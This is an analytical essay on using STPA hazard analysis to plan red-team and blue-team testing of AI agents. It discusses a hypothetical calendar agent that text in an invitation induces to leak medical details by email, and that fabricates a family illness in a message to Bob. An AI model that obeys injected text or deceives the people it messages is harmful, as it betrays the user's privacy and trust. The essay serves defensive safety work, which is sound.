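The testers can check the automatic stop without involving a model or an outsider. They leave one of their own computers off the approved list and have a simple program try to contact it. The run should end, and the record should show how long that took. They should also check that a normal run finishes, since someone will be tempted to switch off a stop that interrupts legitimate tests.

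This reading cannot show that an earlier STPA analysis would have prevented these cases, because the hazard is easy to name after companies have disclosed them. An analysis on paper can establish that somebody must check a test's setting before each run, what they must compare it with, and who has to stop the run if the check was wrong, but it cannot find a wrong setting in a particular test.

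## What the analysis misses and what it costs

A wrong setting is hard to find on paper because the analyst studies a description of the system, which may differ from the running system. This is also the reason for the most basic objection to STPA, that even a systematic analysis of a diagram covers only what the diagram includes.

### A complete walk through an incomplete diagram

Supporters of STPA make strong claims about its coverage. In a December 2024 USENIX article, Google site reliability engineers write that it gives them a structured way to find all the scenarios in which a controller could break a safety requirement.

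The analysis covers only the commands that somebody drew. A diagram with 20 commands produces up to 80 questions, four for each command, and a reviewer can confirm that somebody answered each one. If the system also has a command that nobody drew, its four questions are missing, but the rest of the analysis looks just as complete. Suppose the calendar agent's developers left in an old tool called `delete_event` and forgot about it. An analyst who draws only the three known tools will write no UCA for deletion, so the blue team will not restrict the old tool and the red team will not test it.

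The best reply is to start with a few broad boxes, because a forgotten part will usually fall inside one of them. The UCA "the model changes the calendar when the user has not approved the change" applies to `delete_event` even if the analyst has never heard of it. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical diagram for one of the company's systems has only 10 to 15 boxes. A four-box diagram was enough to reveal that a controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions. But Holthaus reports that choosing the right level of abstraction was a major difficulty for people in a two-day workshop.

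A team can also check the diagram against the running system. The blue team can list every tool the agent can call, and the red team can scan for machines and connections, as cyber red teams already do. Anything they find that doesn't fit in one of the diagram's boxes is a gap in the diagram.

### STPA against fault trees and FMEA

An incomplete list may still be better than the lists other methods produce. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst lists how each component could fail and works out the effect on the whole system.

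The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. They worked in three groups of seven. Each group used each technique once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The groups had two hours of training before each task and two hours to do it. After each task, each group wrote a joint list of safety requirements for the software, so the results rest on nine lists.

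| Average per list | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70.0% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA seems the most thorough of the three techniques and also the slowest. The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, but the measure is weaker than it looks. Because the researchers had no reference list of the requirements that the system really needed, the first row gives each list as a share of everything the three techniques produced. These shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, as they would if a requirement that two groups found counted twice, so the row in effect compares the lengths of the lists.

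More findings were not necessarily better findings, because a vague requirement counted as much as a precise one and nobody judged which requirements would have prevented an accident. The second row is more informative because padding a list does not easily add new types of requirement. In that row, STPA is well ahead of fault trees but only slightly ahead of FMEA.

The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so some may have had more to write. Their average share of the requirements was about a third larger than the FMEA groups' share, but only about a tenth larger per minute of work. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also built a program that supports STPA, so a repeat by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

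For a red team, the larger problem is that all three techniques come from safety engineering. Security analysts are more likely to use attack trees or STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of threats such as spoofing, tampering and information disclosure, and the Stuttgart experiment included neither. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) mentions a case study in which Wei and Madnick applied STPA-Sec and another security method, CHASSIS, to software updates for cars. Yu et al. consider STPA-Sec better for strategic questions early in a design and CHASSIS better for technical detail later, because CHASSIS needs use cases and sequence diagrams. A case study like this can show how two methods differ, but not which one a new team would use more successfully.

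### Secrets that no command carries

Some security specialists object that a method built around commands overlooks information. Yu et al. use the example of car software updates, where the main commands are requests and responses that pass between an external computer and the car's control units. An STPA-Sec analyst asks whether the car might accept an illegal request or lose a valid response. An eavesdropper causes neither, so the analysis does not directly reveal that somebody could be listening.

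Yu et al. cite earlier critics who reached a similar view. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner reported in 2016 that STPA-Sec gave too little guidance on deliberate causes and left out data exchanges not directly connected to control. They also found that it could not cover properties such as confidentiality.

These criticisms were fairer in 2016 than they are now. Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook covers leaks and interception. The calendar agent's leak needed no special treatment because the secret went out in a command, `send_email`.

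But the critics are right that the analysis can miss a place from which data can be stolen. Suppose a maintenance program copies the calendar to a backup every night. The backup issues no commands, and no controller relies on it for feedback, so an analyst could leave it out of the control structure without breaking any rule of the method. A thief who copied the backup would still learn about the medical appointment. The analyst could treat "copy the calendar" as a command, but only after remembering that the backup exists.

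Several variants of the method are meant to fill this gap. STPA-SafeSec, by Friedberg and colleagues, links the abstract diagram to the physical components that implement it. The single arrow for `send_email` would become a connector, a network and a mail server, each of which an attacker could target. STPA-SafeSec also puts safety and security constraints side by side so an analyst can see where they conflict. Yu et al. credit it with covering security problems that have no effect on safety. However, *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA* (Altawairqi and Maarek, 2019) describes the causes that STPA-SafeSec adds as threats to integrity and availability, which would leave out confidentiality.

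Yu et al. propose a variant, STPA-DFSec, which keeps the general steps of STPA but uses a diagram of how data moves and who processes it. The calendar's backup would appear in this diagram because it holds data. They applied both STPA-Sec and STPA-DFSec to a digital car key and concluded that STPA-DFSec identifies information problems more directly. The data diagram does not replace the control structure, so a team that wants both views has to draw and maintain two diagrams.

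A method by Torkildson, Li and Johnsen requires less work. It converts the existing control structure into a data-flow diagram by turning command and feedback arrows into data channels. Yu et al. object that this diagram is still based on the control loops and can miss anything outside them. In the example, the backup would be missing from both diagrams.

Altawairqi and Maarek address the lack of guidance on deliberate causes by combining STPA with attack-defence trees, which are attack trees that also show countermeasures. The tree has the attacker's aims at the top, ways to tamper with each part of a control loop below them, and the vulnerable components where the attack could begin at the bottom. Their example is an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, in which the attackers entered through a phishing email, reached the production network and disabled the furnace's safety settings.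 An analyst using the tree has to consider an attack on every part of the loop, not just the attacks that come to mind.

The same example shows that a long, well-organised list can still contain bad entries. In one of its UCAs, the computer fails to open the water valve when the hot-air valve is closed. The matching constraint should require the computer to open the water valve, but the published version forbids opening it. Both entries have labels and the constraint refers to the right UCA, so checking for missing links would not reveal the error. A blue team that implemented the constraint as published would create the hazard it was trying to prevent.

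### The dispute over probability

STPA attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, because Leveson and Thomas consider them meaningless for software errors and human decisions.

An outage at Google in 2021 shows how wrong an estimate can be. According to the USENIX article, a program reduced the computing resources allotted to any service that consistently used less than its quota. It received incorrect feedback about a critical service and scheduled a cut that would leave the service with far less than it needed. The cut was scheduled several weeks ahead so that somebody could object, but nobody was told about it, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect.

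An engineer who multiplied the chance of a false reading by the chance that the staff would overlook the cut would have greatly underestimated the chance of the outage, because with no notification the staff were almost certain to overlook the cut. To find that mistake, the engineer would have had to ask what feedback reached the staff, which an STPA analyst asks anyway.

Google's engineers used to allow each service a small budget of errors, which works for a web page that occasionally fails to load. They now consider no privacy breach or data loss acceptable, so showing that such a loss is rare is not enough.

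A team with a fixed amount of time still has to decide which scenarios to test first. If it has ten working days and each test takes half a day, it can test 20 of 150 scenarios. Whoever picks those 20 is ranking the scenarios, even if they just take the first 20 on the list.

FMEA analysts rank failures by scoring each one for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it, then usually multiplying the scores to get a risk priority number. With invented scores out of ten, a leak by the calendar agent might get 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 and a wrong meeting time 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. The two tie, although only the wrong time is easy to correct. The number also goes out of date quickly, because it depends heavily on what attackers know. If somebody publishes an invitation that reliably causes the leak, the leak's likelihood score might rise from 2 to 8 and its total to 144, with no change in the agent.

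The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a team can use likelihood to decide what to test first without dropping anything from the list. Mylius notes that analysts can apply STPA in stages, beginning with the losses that matter most. Altawairqi and Maarek would use attacker profiles to set priorities, but add that a profile should not stop the team from exploring other profiles.

Rough ranges are often enough to set the order of testing. Suppose a team rates the harm from a leak at 100 and from a wrong meeting time at 2. It thinks an attacker has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of causing the leak and a 5 to 40 per cent chance of causing the wrong time. The expected harm is then 1 to 10 for the leak and 0.1 to 0.8 for the wrong time, so the leak comes first wherever the true values lie in those ranges. If the expected-harm ranges overlapped, the order would depend on a guess, and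 the team could run a few quick tests of each before committing its time.

### Knowing the harmful output but not the input

According to Holthaus, STPA persuades many software engineers because working out which decisions could be unsafe can narrow their search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred. This doesn't work inside a language model, where no particular lines contain a decision such as whether to email Bob.

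The analysis of the calendar agent can establish that `send_email` must not give Bob medical details and that text in an invitation might cause it to, but it cannot identify which text would. A model that recognises 50,000 different tokens (the short pieces of text it reads) could receive about 10^94 different sequences of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many to list in a context table. Someone has to try different wordings, guided by experience or by a search program.

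The blue team may not need to know the wording if a safeguard, such as the email guard, checks the result. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, treat a language model as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or invent facts, and they look for safeguards elsewhere in the system. This helps only where something can check the output. If the agent wrongly tells the user that the afternoon is free, the email guard can't catch the error because no email passes through it.

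Open-ended attack also finds harms that the analyst never listed. A tester might notice that the agent invents a family illness to explain a change to Bob. The message gives the correct time and reveals nothing private, so it counts as safe in the context table, but the user would object. The team should then add the hazard to its list and a column for it to the table. In the drone war game, testers who kept to blue's list would have missed the 11 of red's 21 attacks that blue had not anticipated.

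A red team therefore needs some time to test without the list. The experiments on driving software and drones do not show how much, because none compared directed testing with skilled, open-ended attack. A team could start by dividing its time evenly between the two, then adjust the split based on where it finds more of the serious problems.

### Hours, engineers and scenarios

Few figures for the cost of STPA have been published, and most come from people who favour it. Mylius relays the results of a pilot at Google, which Falzone and Thomas reported in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Catching these defects at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The work amounts to five months of one engineer's time if "part-time" means half of each week, or two months if it means one day a week. The claim about the incidents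 is a judgement made in hindsight, and a cause is easier to recognise on a list once you know how the system failed. Still, four major incidents at a company of Google's size would cost far more than a few months' salary.

The USENIX article gives a lower figure for later work, "engineer-weeks" for each analysis, and reports that these analyses found hundreds of scenarios. MIT's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a workshop slide deck, describes a smaller analysis of a programme that curates training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months. The total was about 50 hours, which appears to count all three people's time. The slides describe the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

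The team also has to work through the analysis's output, which can be large. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) examines a language-processing system at the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes. The system reads managers' weekly reports, picks out negative passages and looks for similar problems across customers. The analysis used 13 control structures and produced 69 loss scenarios that involved a UCA, 86 that did not, and more than 100 proposed mitigations.

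They do not report how long this took. Their breakdown of the 69 scenarios adds up to 83, perhaps because some belong to more than one group. The total also depends on the procedure, since 39 of the entries come from asking the same three questions about each control structure. Even so, somebody has to read all 155 scenarios, which would take almost 39 hours at 15 minutes each, not counting the time to fix anything.

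| Analysis | Reported work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time, five months | Defects behind at least four major incidents |
| Google's later analyses | Engineer-weeks each | Hundreds of scenarios |
| Training programme | Three people, about 50 hours in total | An accurate but not exhaustive analysis |
| Aerospace Corporation | Not reported | 155 scenarios, more than 100 mitigations |

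The method also requires training. Google began teaching STPA in 2021 with a class of 40, and later built a three-day workshop around one of its own systems. Holthaus reports that the workshop filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to try the method on their own systems. Google has since been preparing short recordings with homework, hoping that people will begin a real analysis while they learn.

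These figures make a full STPA hard to justify for a small product. A company whose agent has three tools might spend more on the analysis than it spent on the agent. It could still pick the worst loss it could suffer, draw the one control loop that leads to it, and fill in a table for one command in an afternoon. This would omit a great deal, but it would give the red team a better starting point than a general instruction to attack the agent.

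### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA consists of asking the same questions about every item on a list, which a language model does quickly and cheaply. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to analyze a chatbot that recommends walking trails. They listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, from users to local businesses, and derived 145 losses. The model then produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. With its help, they merged these into 50.

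Some of the results were useful. One hazard was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions, and Hong and colleagues say they discovered many hazards they would not otherwise have anticipated. Other entries fit the definitions loosely. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" is a missing solution, not a hazard. One UCA, upgrading the model without thorough analysis, gives a red team no specific situation to set up.

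Hong and colleagues present the work as an illustration and did not compare it with an expert's analysis. They found that the lists quickly became unmanageable, and they warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model, or produce a superficial analysis because they have no safety training. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might write better entries, but the person choosing among them would still need to understand the system.

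*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) tested a stricter tool, in which ordinary software controls the structure of the analysis. For every command in the diagram, the software creates four slots, one for each type of UCA, and the language model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. This stops the model from skipping a question, but its answers can still be poor.

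Five models used the tool to analyse an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Given the same descriptions and instructions, the model with the shortest lists averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system, and the one with the longest averaged 183. A team's list could therefore be four times as long because the team chose a model from a different supplier. No safety engineers judged the lists, so the study does not show which were better.

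Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse itself. They had already used STPA to derive eight principles for governing such tools, including logging every call to a model and treating the system's description as possibly hostile. A strong pair of models covered all eight, and a weaker pair covered three. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models' ability limited the analysis, and that the strong pair had recovered the principles from the tool's design.

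That conclusion is too generous. The models' instructions in this test included the eight principles, so the result does not show that the models derived them. The models were not merely repeating the principles, though, since these almost never appeared when the tool analysed the braking system under the same instructions. The weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs when given no principles, compared with 3.0 when given the full set.

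The scoring is also rough. A program searched each analysis for keywords, so longer analyses had more chances to match, and a second model that scored the same analyses agreed with the program only moderately. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the tool as an aid to expert review. Their experiments cost tens of dollars in total. Now that language models can write the lists cheaply, the main expense is paying experts to check them.

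### One omission, inherited by both teams

Tetteh and colleagues also gave the tool descriptions of itself of different lengths. A 66-word description mentioned the log of model calls but not the component that compares different models' answers. The resulting analysis covered the principle about logging but missed the one about comparing answers. With a 490-word description that gave more detail about the same components, the analysis covered all eight principles.

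Red and blue teams that share a model-written analysis run a serious risk of missing the same hazards. If the description of the calendar agent omits `delete_event`, the blue team will have no constraint on deletion and the red team will have no test for it. Both teams may then take their agreement as a sign that the analysis is complete. Asking a second language model would not help if it read the same description. Tetteh and colleagues tested a single tool, not a pair of teams, so nobody yet knows how often this would happen in practice.

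Two lists can also look more independent than they are. An early version of the tool matched entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement between models that used different names for the same controllers. Matching by shared words worked better, but still fell 43 to 61 percentage points short of a method that compared meanings. A red team that finds few of its phrases in the blue team's list should check whether it has found new problems or only reworded the blue team's.

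The simplest protection is not to show the shared diagram to some of the red team, as in the drone war game. The organisation can also test for inherited omissions by having someone outside both teams remove one real component, such as `update_event`, from the description before the language model sees it. That person then records when anyone notices. If neither team has noticed by the end of the exercise, both have been trusting the description, and an accidental omission would probably have gone unnoticed too.
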